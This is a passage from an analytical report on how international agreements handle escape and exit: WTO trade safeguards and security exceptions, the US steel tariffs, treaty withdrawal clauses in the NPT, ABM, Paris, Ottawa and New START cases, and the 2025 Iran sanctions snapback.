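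The 1995 reform offers a rough test of whether governments use an escape more when the penalty for using it falls. They imposed 20 trade safeguards from 1995 to 2000, hardly more per year than before, despite the new free period. Australia, Canada and the European Community, which had used Article XIX often, imposed none. This does not refute the model, because the conditions became stricter at the same time and antidumping was still easier to use. Governments imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997 alone. The episode shows that reducing the penalty for one escape has little effect on its use while an easier substitute is available.

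Rosendorff and Milner's example of the opposite mistake, making escape too difficult, is Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, in which governments kept their currencies close to agreed rates. Members could negotiate a new rate, but they became less willing to allow this as monetary union approached. Britain and Italy left in 1992. Speculators and high German interest rates also pushed them out, so the case is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it.

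### The American steel tariffs of 2002

In June 2001 the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, began investigating steel imports at the administration's request. It found that imports were injuring or threatening many parts of the industry. On 5 March 2002 President George W. Bush ordered tariffs of 8% to 30% on ten categories of steel (Patterson 2003, *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*). The tariffs took effect on 20 March for three years, the same period during which exporters could not retaliate if the tariffs were lawful.

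The European Commission (2002) proposed to retaliate in full from 20 March 2005 if the US steel tariffs were still in place, or immediately if the WTO found them unlawful. It could act earlier in the second case because the retaliation-free period protects only trade safeguards that follow the rules. In June 2002 the Council unanimously adopted a regulation under which extra duties on $2,243 million of American exports would begin automatically five days after a WTO ruling against the tariffs, according to Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard*. The ministers had therefore made enforcement the default, unlike in the deficit procedure.

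The EU chose products from states that mattered in American elections and put duties of 8% to 100% on them. International Law Group's *Economic Sanctions* puts the revenue at €626 million. The revenue was not supposed to exceed what the United States was charging on European steel.

Eight WTO members, including the EU, Japan, China and Brazil, brought complaints. In July 2003 a WTO panel found all ten tariffs unlawful, and on 10 November the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, largely agreed, faulting the commission's reasoning. The commission had blamed the import surge on the Asian and Russian financial crises and the strong dollar. The judges accepted that these events might have caused the surge, but said the commission had not explained how. It also had not shown that the increase was recent, sudden and sharp enough. And it had counted steel from Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan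 when it assessed the injury, although the tariffs exempted those countries.

This test was much stricter than the one in the hat case and closer to the one the German court applied in 2023. The tariffs therefore count as a breach, not a valid escape.

Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December 2003, six days before the WTO formally adopted the ruling and eleven days before the European duties were due. In his *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards* (2003), he said that the tariffs had "achieved their purpose" and that economic circumstances had changed. The proclamation in the Federal Register (2003) relied on a law that allows a president to end a trade safeguard for that reason. USTR, the president's trade office, argued that the tariffs' benefits to the industry had outweighed their costs to consumers for 21 months but would no longer do so.

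The timing suggests that the threat was decisive, though the administration denied that it had influenced the decision. The commission had delivered its midterm review in September, but the president did not repeal the tariffs until the week before the ruling became final. The official explanation has some basis, since steel prices had risen and American law provided for a review halfway through. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met* reported that the repeal angered the steel industry and many Republicans in steel-producing states, and that Japan and China had also threatened retaliation.

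The penalty for escaping, however, was delayed. WTO remedies normally apply only from the ruling onward, so the United States kept its protection for 21 months of the planned three years without suffering European retaliation. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government bears the penalty in the same period in which it escapes. Here it could keep the protection through the congressional elections of November 2002 and stop just before the penalty began. A government that cares mainly about the next election would find that worthwhile, even if it expected to lose the case.

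### Does flexibility deepen cooperation?

Escape clauses would be worth some abuse if they led governments to promise more. Rosendorff and Milner expected them to make agreements easier to reach, because a government that can adjust later has less reason to fight over every term. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this by comparing countries with and without a domestic antidumping law, which a government needs before it can use antidumping as an escape.

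Joining the WTO itself makes a country more likely to adopt an antidumping law, so a simple comparison of countries with and without one would mislead. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore modeled the two decisions together. After this correction, countries with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO. They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

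These results support the view that flexibility lets countries make deeper promises. They fit less well with the view that an escape must be burdensome to use, since antidumping is the less burdensome option. The correction also depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the law from other differences between countries, such as having a capable trade ministry. Because antidumping duties come on top of ordinary tariffs, a country can lower its tariffs and still protect the industries that complain most.

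The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called this substitution the "Law of Constant Protection", meaning that when governments give up one kind of protection, another appears. He did not believe the law held over the long run. In *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc suggests that this was because total protection fell so much in the second half of the twentieth century. Substitution can therefore weaken a promise without cancelling it.

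Pelc's earlier work raises a more direct problem for the model. Helfer reports that both compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined until they played only a trivial role, whereas the model implies that a government that wants its partners' trust should be eager to compensate them. Governments came to rely instead on what Pelc calls appeals to exception. A country using the clause had to show that its circumstances met the stated conditions, and other countries could challenge it before the WTO.

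An escape clause can therefore require proof of a crisis instead of penalizing countries that use it, but someone has to judge the proof. A penalty works even when outsiders cannot tell whether a crisis is real, which could matter for AI commitments. Requiring proof is easier on a country in real trouble, because it does not add a penalty to the crisis. Pelc argues that escape clauses exist mainly to identify valid necessity and keep its effects from spreading, since rules can do little to control what governments do during an emergency.

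### National security, an escape without a price

The GATT has another escape clause, which requires no compensation and has no time limit. Article XXI lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" make this exception at least partly self-judged, much like the clauses in arms treaties that let a state leave when it decides its "supreme interests" are in danger.

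There are good reasons not to require compensation for using this escape clause. A country at war should not have to compensate its enemy for cutting off trade, and few governments would let foreign judges decide what their survival requires. For decades governments used the clause sparingly, probably because each knew that others could follow its example.

A WTO panel first ruled on the clause in April 2019, after Ukraine challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Central Asia. Russia argued, with US support, that the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel disagreed and held that judges could decide whether a war or emergency existed, while a government using the clause could largely define its own security interests if it acted in good faith and its measures were plausibly connected to those interests. Russia still won because its relations with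 Ukraine since 2014 clearly counted as an emergency.

The United States had meanwhile cited national security to protect its metal producers. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum under a law on imports that threaten national security. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The American government had cited a worldwide glut of steel and aluminum, which the panels did not consider serious enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. It also appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The appeals kept the rulings from taking effect.

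The EU had treated the US tariffs as trade safeguards, which would have given it a right to retaliate. In 2018 the European Commission described its planned duties on American goods as a suspension of "substantially equivalent trade concessions" under the Agreement on Safeguards. China and Turkey retaliated on the same grounds, and the United States challenged their retaliation at the WTO. In 2023 panels sided with the United States because the agreement does not cover measures that a government takes under other GATT articles, and the United States had relied on Article XXI, the security exception. It had therefore avoided the lawful retaliation that safeguards can face under Article XIX, although other panels had already found that the security exception did not apply.

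Bush's steel tariffs lasted 21 months. Trump's were still in force in some form seven years later, although President Biden had exempted imports from the EU, Japan and Britain up to a quota. In March 2025 Trump ended such exemptions and raised the aluminum tariff to 25%, then in June doubled the steel and aluminum tariffs to 50% for almost every country. His administration used the same law to impose tariffs on cars and copper.

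Canada still retaliated against the American metal tariffs in March 2025. The EU prepared its own duties but suspended them, and in July it accepted an American tariff of 15% on most of its exports. In May, India told the WTO that it would suspend equivalent tariff cuts under the Agreement on Safeguards. The United States replied that its tariffs were security measures, so India had no right to retaliate under that agreement.

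## Treaty withdrawal clauses

Arms control treaties, much like the trade system's security exception, let each state decide for itself whether its vital interests are in danger. But a state that invokes this test leaves the whole treaty instead of setting one duty aside. A government that expects a burdensome duty can leave before it takes effect, and nobody can then accuse it of breaking that duty. The harm to the other parties depends on how long the government must keep complying after it announces its exit, and on what they can do in that time.

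### The default rules

Governments usually agree on the terms for leaving when they write a treaty. Under Article 54 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state may leave on those terms, or at any time if every other party consents. If a treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 lets a state leave without that consent only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must then give 12 months' notice.

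The phrase about a treaty's nature was a compromise. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), the lawyers who drafted the convention disagreed about which treaties a state could leave. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed letting states leave alliances and most trade agreements but binding them indefinitely to peace, disarmament and boundary treaties. The drafters split over his proposal and settled on vaguer wording, which left governments to argue over each treaty separately.

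In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, and the UN Secretary-General held that North Korea needed the consent of all the other parties. In 2000 North Korea submitted a long-overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still bound. Around 1950 the Soviet Union and its allies had walked out of the World Health Organization, which also had no exit clause. They later returned, treated their absence as a pause and paid part of the dues they had missed. In both cases the lack of an exit clause kept the states legally bound but could not make them cooperate.

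As a last resort, a state may invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaching its obligations to the other parties. It must normally give the other parties three months to object before it leaves or suspends the treaty.

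Courts rarely accept this argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to abandon a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia twenty years earlier. Communism had since collapsed in both countries and Czechoslovakia had split in two, but the judges held that Hungary's duties had not changed radically enough to justify ending the treaty.

### The parts of a withdrawal clause

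A withdrawal clause can include a waiting period during which no party may leave, a notice period, a duty to give reasons, and limits on when a withdrawal can take effect. Five treaties combine these parts differently.

| Treaty | Waiting period | Notice | Reasons required | Limit on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | None | 3 months | Extraordinary events that endanger the state's supreme interests | None |
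| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | None | 6 months | The same | None |
| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997 | None | 6 months | A full explanation | No exit takes effect while the state is fighting an armed conflict |
| New START, 2010 | None | 3 months | The same as in the NPT | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | 3 years after the agreement takes effect for the state | 12 months | None | None |

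The NPT's reasons requirement is in Article X, which Arms Control Law's *ESIL Reflections on NPT Withdrawal (UPDATED)* (2012) quotes. The events a state cites must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", and the state must describe them to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. But a state may leave if "it decides" that such events have put its supreme interests in danger, and no one else has to agree.

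Some treaties also bind a state after it has left. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, investments made before a state leaves stay protected for another 20 years (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*). Such a clause suits a treaty that encourages investment in power stations, because investors cannot move them during a year's notice.

Notice protects the other parties only if it lasts long enough for them to respond. Suppose they need r months to respond to an exit, the notice period is n months, and the leaving state needs another b months to build whatever the treaty had banned. Its head start is r − n − b months, or zero if the result is negative. If r is 12, n is 3 and b is 6, the head start is three months. If the state did all its preparation while still a party, b falls to zero and the head start grows to nine months. A short notice period can therefore be safe for weapons that take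 years to build, but dangerous if a state can legally complete most of the preparation before giving notice.

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined whether governments fit these clauses to the problem each agreement addresses. They took a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, most of them between two states, and found that 60% had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) reports that their analysis of notice periods covered 86 agreements, about the number in the sample with an exit clause.

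Helfer reports from this work that notice periods were longer in treaties where each party could gain by cheating while the others complied, and that waiting periods were longer where a government was likely to be tempted later to drop a policy it supported when it signed (the problem of time inconsistency). Both choices make sense, since notice reduces the gain from a surprise exit and a waiting period keeps a government in the treaty if the temptation comes early. The findings describe negotiators' choices and don't show whether the clauses worked.

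Governments seldom agree to long notice periods for withdrawal, even in environmental agreements, where cheating is tempting. Peacock and colleagues coded 619 such agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34% required exactly 12 months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and only about 2% required more. The remaining 36% specified no notice period.

### How often states leave

Helfer studied 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN and counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. States had withdrawn from only 191 of those agreements, or 3.5%. They ratified multilateral treaties about 32,000 times in the same period, roughly 21 times for every withdrawal. The withdrawal rate stayed level or fell slightly over the last fifty years of the period.

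Many of these withdrawals were routine. For example, a state that ratifies an updated labor or shipping convention often has to leave the old one, which does not reduce its overall commitment. Other states left to bargain for changes. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1980s, and rejoined both after pressing them to change. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many governments left to avoid a duty that was about to bind them.

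Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* describes a newer count of 488 exits from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, with no increase over the last 10 to 15 years. However, Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, finds that African states have withdrawn from treaties more often over the past decade, and much more often in the past four years, with several West African governments leaving together.

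A government that dislikes a treaty can stay in it and quietly stop complying, and no treaty office would record that as an exit. A low number of withdrawals therefore doesn't prove that withdrawal clauses restrain governments.

### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty, found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In early 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it considered the agency's bias.

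The other parties used the three-month notice period to press North Korea to stay. On 1 April the United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. American diplomats met North Korean officials in New York, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending it for as long as it considered necessary. A deal the following year froze its plutonium production until late 2002.

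In this case the notice period worked as intended, leaving time for talks before the withdrawal took effect. The requirement to give reasons helped a little, since it gave the depositaries something specific to dispute and brought the matter before the Security Council. But nobody had ruled North Korea's reasons invalid, and it stayed because the United States offered talks, and later fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

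The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of having a secret uranium program. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993, so it only had to end the suspension.

This reading is hard to defend. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but neither the convention nor the NPT provides for suspending a notice period and resuming it ten years later. If they did, any government could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and keep the right to leave overnight, which would defeat the purpose of requiring notice. On the stricter view, North Korea needed to give a new notice and remained a party until at least 10 April 2003.

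The other parties never settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. At a treaty meeting that spring, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that delegates would not have to decide whether to display it. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council did nothing until North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear device in 2006. The Council then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, but North Korea has not done so.

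By not deciding whether North Korea had left the NPT, governments could still claim that its weapons were illegal and avoid accepting its one-day notice. But this also meant that no government had to respond when the three-month notice period would have ended. In 2009 the Security Council promised to address any future NPT withdrawal without delay. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which the Vienna Convention already implied.

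North Korea also shows that a notice period is less useful when a party can prepare before giving notice. The NPT allows a party to produce plutonium if inspectors can monitor it. When North Korea expelled the inspectors, it had about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage, containing enough plutonium for several bombs. It could not have built up that stock within the treaty's three-month notice period, but it could start using it well before the period ended.

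### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it could not block retaliation. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia and three other former Soviet states six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave as its reasons that more states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and that several states were developing long-range missiles.

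These events were certainly related to missile defense. It is less clear whether they were extraordinary, because missiles had been spreading for decades and North Korea had not yet tested one that could reach the American mainland. The Bush administration had also wanted a missile defense before the attacks of 11 September, which it cited to explain its decision. But the treaty left this judgment to the United States, and no court or joint body had the power to review it. Thirty-two members of the House sued over a different question, whether a president could leave the treaty without Congress. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002.

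Bush met the treaty's terms, and the six-month notice period gave Russia time to respond. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. On 24 May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty on cutting deployed nuclear warheads. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Both countries had ratified it, but it had never taken effect.

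The United States broke ground on missile silos in Alaska two days after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It installed the first interceptor there in July 2004, more than two and a half years after notifying Russia that it would withdraw. Neither side could gain much from surprise, since everyone could see the construction and a few interceptors could not stop Russia's arsenal.

The longer-term result was worse. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, designed to get past missile defenses, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway. Six months' notice could help only with the immediate danger, not with the loss of the limits.

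### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a plan for limiting its emissions and report on its progress, but does not legally require it to meet its own target. In May 2016, Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, promised to "cancel" the agreement (Mulligan 2020, *Withdrawal from International Agreements*). Other governments then ratified it unusually fast, and it took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump's election.

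The waiting period for leaving the Paris Agreement mattered largely because of its timing. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not give formal notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election, which Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on taking office, and the United States became a party again after 107 days outside the agreement.

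Huikuri and Shim take this to show that the exit clause muted the real impact of the withdrawal. The clause did mute the effect on membership, as American negotiators kept their seats and no other state followed the United States out during those years. But the notice period could not protect actions that the agreement had never made compulsory. Trump announced in 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out its emissions plan, and he refused to pay the remaining $2 billion of an American pledge to a UN climate fund.

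The second exit was faster. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, and the UN received the notice a week later. The three-year waiting period had long since passed, so the United States left a year after giving notice, on 27 January 2026. This time the president's order declared that the United States would treat its obligations as ended as soon as it gave notice, which the agreement does not allow. The United States then missed an April 2025 deadline to report its emissions. This was a minor but clear case of reneging during a notice period, and the other parties had no penalty to apply.

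Leaving the Paris Agreement takes at least a year, but a state can return 30 days after filing a document. Quick return limits the damage from one government's decision, and the other parties welcomed it when the United States rejoined in 2021. But it means that they have to treat an American climate promise as lasting only until the next change of president. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. Only members of that convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

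The agreement does not require a withdrawing state to give reasons, and such a requirement would probably have changed little. Trump gave reasons anyway, in speeches and orders, and no reviewer had the power to reject them.

### Landmines near the Russian border

The Ottawa convention bans antipersonnel mines, which kill and maim civilians long after a war ends. Russia never joined. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced similar plans in April.

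| State | Notice received by the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments followed the rules: they gave six months' notice, explained their reasons and were at peace when the notice period ended. The convention requires a "full explanation" but sets no standard for an adequate reason, so the requirement could not prevent a withdrawal. It did require the governments to defend their choice in public, which they did willingly.

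Here the other parties used the six months' notice differently, to plead for the treaty. Most were friendly states that did not need to arm themselves against Finnish or Polish mines. Russia had the most reason to prepare, and it got the same warning despite having no duties under the convention.

The limit on timing had more effect than the requirements to give notice and reasons. Because a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal, a government that thinks it might need mines has to leave while it is at peace. The five states may never fight Russia, but they have given up the ban for as long as they stay outside the convention. A wartime escape clause would have let them keep the ban until an attack came. The convention's supporters would object that armies use mines mainly in wars, so a ban that lapses in wartime would prevent little mine use.

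In June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, to which it had been a party since 2006. Because Ukraine was already at war, the withdrawal could not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July, Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the convention, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. Several other parties objected.

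The convention has no suspension clause, and its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. Article 62 requires a change that the parties did not foresee, but they foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about withdrawing during one. Ukraine could answer that they did not foresee a full-scale invasion by a much larger neighbor that uses mines itself. This argument is morally strong but legally weak, because if every large war counted as a fundamental change, the limit on leaving in wartime would never apply. Ukraine has breached the convention unless Article 62 covers its case.

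The limit has been tested directly only in Ukraine, where it failed to keep the convention in force. It did keep Ukraine formally a party, and the other parties can still ask it to resume its duties and clear its mines after the war. Helfer notes that the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of soldiers and civilians have a similar rule, under which a state at war remains bound until there is peace and prisoners have been returned. Governments can accept that rule more easily because it benefits their own captured soldiers.

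### Russia's suspension of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data and notices whenever certain weapons moved. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty.

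On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, and a law suspending it took effect a week later. Putin complained that the United States wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The foreign ministry claimed that circumstances had changed fundamentally and accused the United States of breaching the treaty. It promised that Russia would stay within the treaty's weapons limits until the treaty expired in February 2026.

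New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia suspended its participation anyway, ending the inspections and data exchanges it disliked. It kept to the treaty's limits because it wanted the United States to do the same, and withdrawal would have freed both countries from them. Suspension also let Russia avoid the notice period and the formal statement of extraordinary events that withdrawal required.

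Russia's best legal argument was that general treaty law permits suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances or a serious breach by the other side. But a state cannot use the first ground if it caused the change by breaching its own obligations, and relations had collapsed largely because Russia invaded Ukraine. On the second ground, Russia had long disputed how the United States converted some bombers and submarine launchers so that they no longer counted under the treaty, but it had kept the treaty going for years anyway. Russia also did not allow three months for objections. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and under this report's definitions it was a breach.

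Russia gave the United States no advance notice that it would suspend New START, but the United States could respond in kind. In March 2023 it stopped sharing its twice-yearly data, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and barred Russian inspectors. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia complied. Russia had not done so when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

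Without inspections, nobody could fully check whether Russia was keeping its promise to stay within the limits. American officials reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they could not be sure. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines there are, but not how many warheads sit on each missile.

Russia had already suspended a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007, though that treaty also provided only for withdrawal. The suspension lasted 16 years, until Russia formally left in 2023. In February 2019, by contrast, the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, and on the same day gave the six months' notice required to withdraw.

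### Easy exit and the value of the promise

Like escape clauses, withdrawal clauses attract members but invite overuse. Helfer adds that a government free to leave can do so openly instead of cheating in secret, but that partners who fear it will leave put less effort into complying themselves.

Peacock and colleagues tracked which states signed environmental agreements between 2004 and 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign if the notice period for withdrawal was longer than a year. This does not support the simple claim that easier exit attracts more members. A government deciding whether to join worries about being trapped, but also about other members leaving after it has paid to comply. The result rests on very few treaties, because notice periods longer than a year are rare. States were also more likely to sign agreements whose notice periods matched those they had accepted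 before, so habit explains part of the pattern.

Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 treaties in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Democracies whose firms invest abroad agreed to shorter commitments with other democracies and longer ones with autocracies, whose promises they trusted less. They would presumably have liked an easy exit for themselves and a hard one for their partner, but the same clause binds both, so holding an autocracy to a longer commitment meant accepting one themselves.

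Withdrawal also has consequences that no treaty sets out. The political scientist Averell Schmidt studied treaties registered with the UN and found that after a state withdraws from one, the treaty's other members ratify fewer agreements with that state. In the trade model, the parties agree on the penalty for an escape beforehand, but a government leaving a treaty can only guess at the penalty, and a powerful one may expect it to be light. Russia, for example, signed a new arms treaty with the United States before the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had taken effect.

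Negotiators who want to discourage opportunistic exits will probably gain more from longer notice periods than from stricter wording about reasons. Notice made a visible difference in 1993, and together with the waiting period it kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for all but the last 11 weeks of Trump's first term. The duty to give reasons prevented none of these exits, even in the treaties that required extraordinary events. It could matter more if an outside body had to accept the reasons, but the nuclear powers have never agreed to that for their own weapons.

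Longer notice periods also have a limit, because a government in a hurry may ignore them. North Korea cut its three months' notice to one day, and Russia avoided its three months by calling its decision a suspension. In both cases inspections had stopped before the announcement, so a party watching for an exit would have learned more from the halt in inspections than from the announcement.

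## The Iran sanctions snapback of 2025

In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and close inspection by the IAEA in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. They might want to restore the sanctions if Iran stopped keeping its side of the deal, but the UN Security Council had adopted many of them from 2006 onward, and only the Council could lift or restore those.

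### Getting around the veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. If the Council had simply lifted the sanctions, Iran could have broken the deal later and relied on Russia or China to veto new ones. If the Council had lifted them for only a few months at a time, the United States could have ended the relief by vetoing a renewal, even if Iran was keeping its promises.

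The negotiators solved this by reversing the question the Council would vote on. They wrote this snapback into Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that they deliberately designed it so that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. It has four steps, according to the resolution's text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) and *Iran* (2025), a guide by the independent research group Security Council Report.

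1. A participant that thinks another is seriously failing to perform takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If the commission fails, the participant notifies the Security Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
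4. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, six old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A veto in step 3 therefore restores the sanctions. Britain, France or the United States, acting alone, could start the clock and then veto the relief. No majority in the Security Council could stop a permanent member determined to restore sanctions, whereas a large enough majority of ministers can still stop a fine under the EU's reversed vote. Germany has no veto, so it would have needed either an ally with one or seven Council members to withhold their votes.

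The trigger was one participant's stated belief, which no inspector or court had to confirm. Russia and China probably found this easier to accept because the whole resolution, including the snapback, would expire on 18 October 2025. The complaining state could also halt the process by telling the Council that the problem had been resolved. Iran had declared that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal, so a state that used the snapback risked losing Iran's remaining cooperation.

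The snapback would also restore all six resolutions in full, with no option for a smaller penalty. This may help explain why the Europeans waited so long. France later said that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, six years before France and its partners triggered the snapback. When UN restrictions on Iran's missile program expired in October 2023, European governments kept their own national sanctions instead of triggering the snapback.

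### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran responded by gradually exceeding the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, and claimed that this notice had started the 30-day period.

The American case depended on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which lists the United States among the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA is the deal's acronym). The Trump administration argued that leaving a nonbinding political deal could not take away a right granted by a Council resolution. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed. In their view, a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and Trump's own 2018 order had referred to "ceasing" American participation.

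The American reading fits paragraph 10 reasonably well, but it would have made the snapback easy to abuse. A state could have left the deal, reimposed its own sanctions while Iran was still complying, and then used Iran's reaction to bring back everyone else's sanctions.

Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency that month, declined to take the matter further because the members did not agree. The Council never voted on continuing the relief. In September the United States still declared that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other government accepted this, the UN did not restore its sanctions list, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

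Resolution 2231 does not specify who decides whether a complaint comes from a genuine participant. In 2020 the Security Council's president and most of its members in effect decided this by taking no action. So a state still needed broad acceptance of its complaint at the start, even though the designers had removed the need for a majority to restore sanctions.

### The European notification of August 2025

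In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement under the NPT. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany warned that they would trigger the snapback by the end of August unless Iran returned to serious negotiations.

As Security Council Report explains, that date would let the process finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. Under the resolution, the sanctions would return even without a vote. But an uncooperative president could have refused to recognize the complaint, as Indonesia had in 2020, which would have made it easier to claim that the process had never started.

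France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) sent their complaint on 28 August. Their *E3 Foreign Ministers’ Notification* (2025) specified that each was "acting individually" as a participant, so opponents had to disqualify all three. The ministers cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. It included several hundred kilograms enriched to 60%, which inspectors could no longer locate. The deal allowed enrichment to only 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

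The 30 days gave the parties time to bargain, as the notice period had in North Korea's case in 1993. The Europeans offered to extend the resolution temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections might restart. But the agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could check before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out.

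South Korea, as the Council's president, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September but delayed the vote while the talks continued. The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief. Nine members voted against: Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States. Guyana and South Korea abstained.

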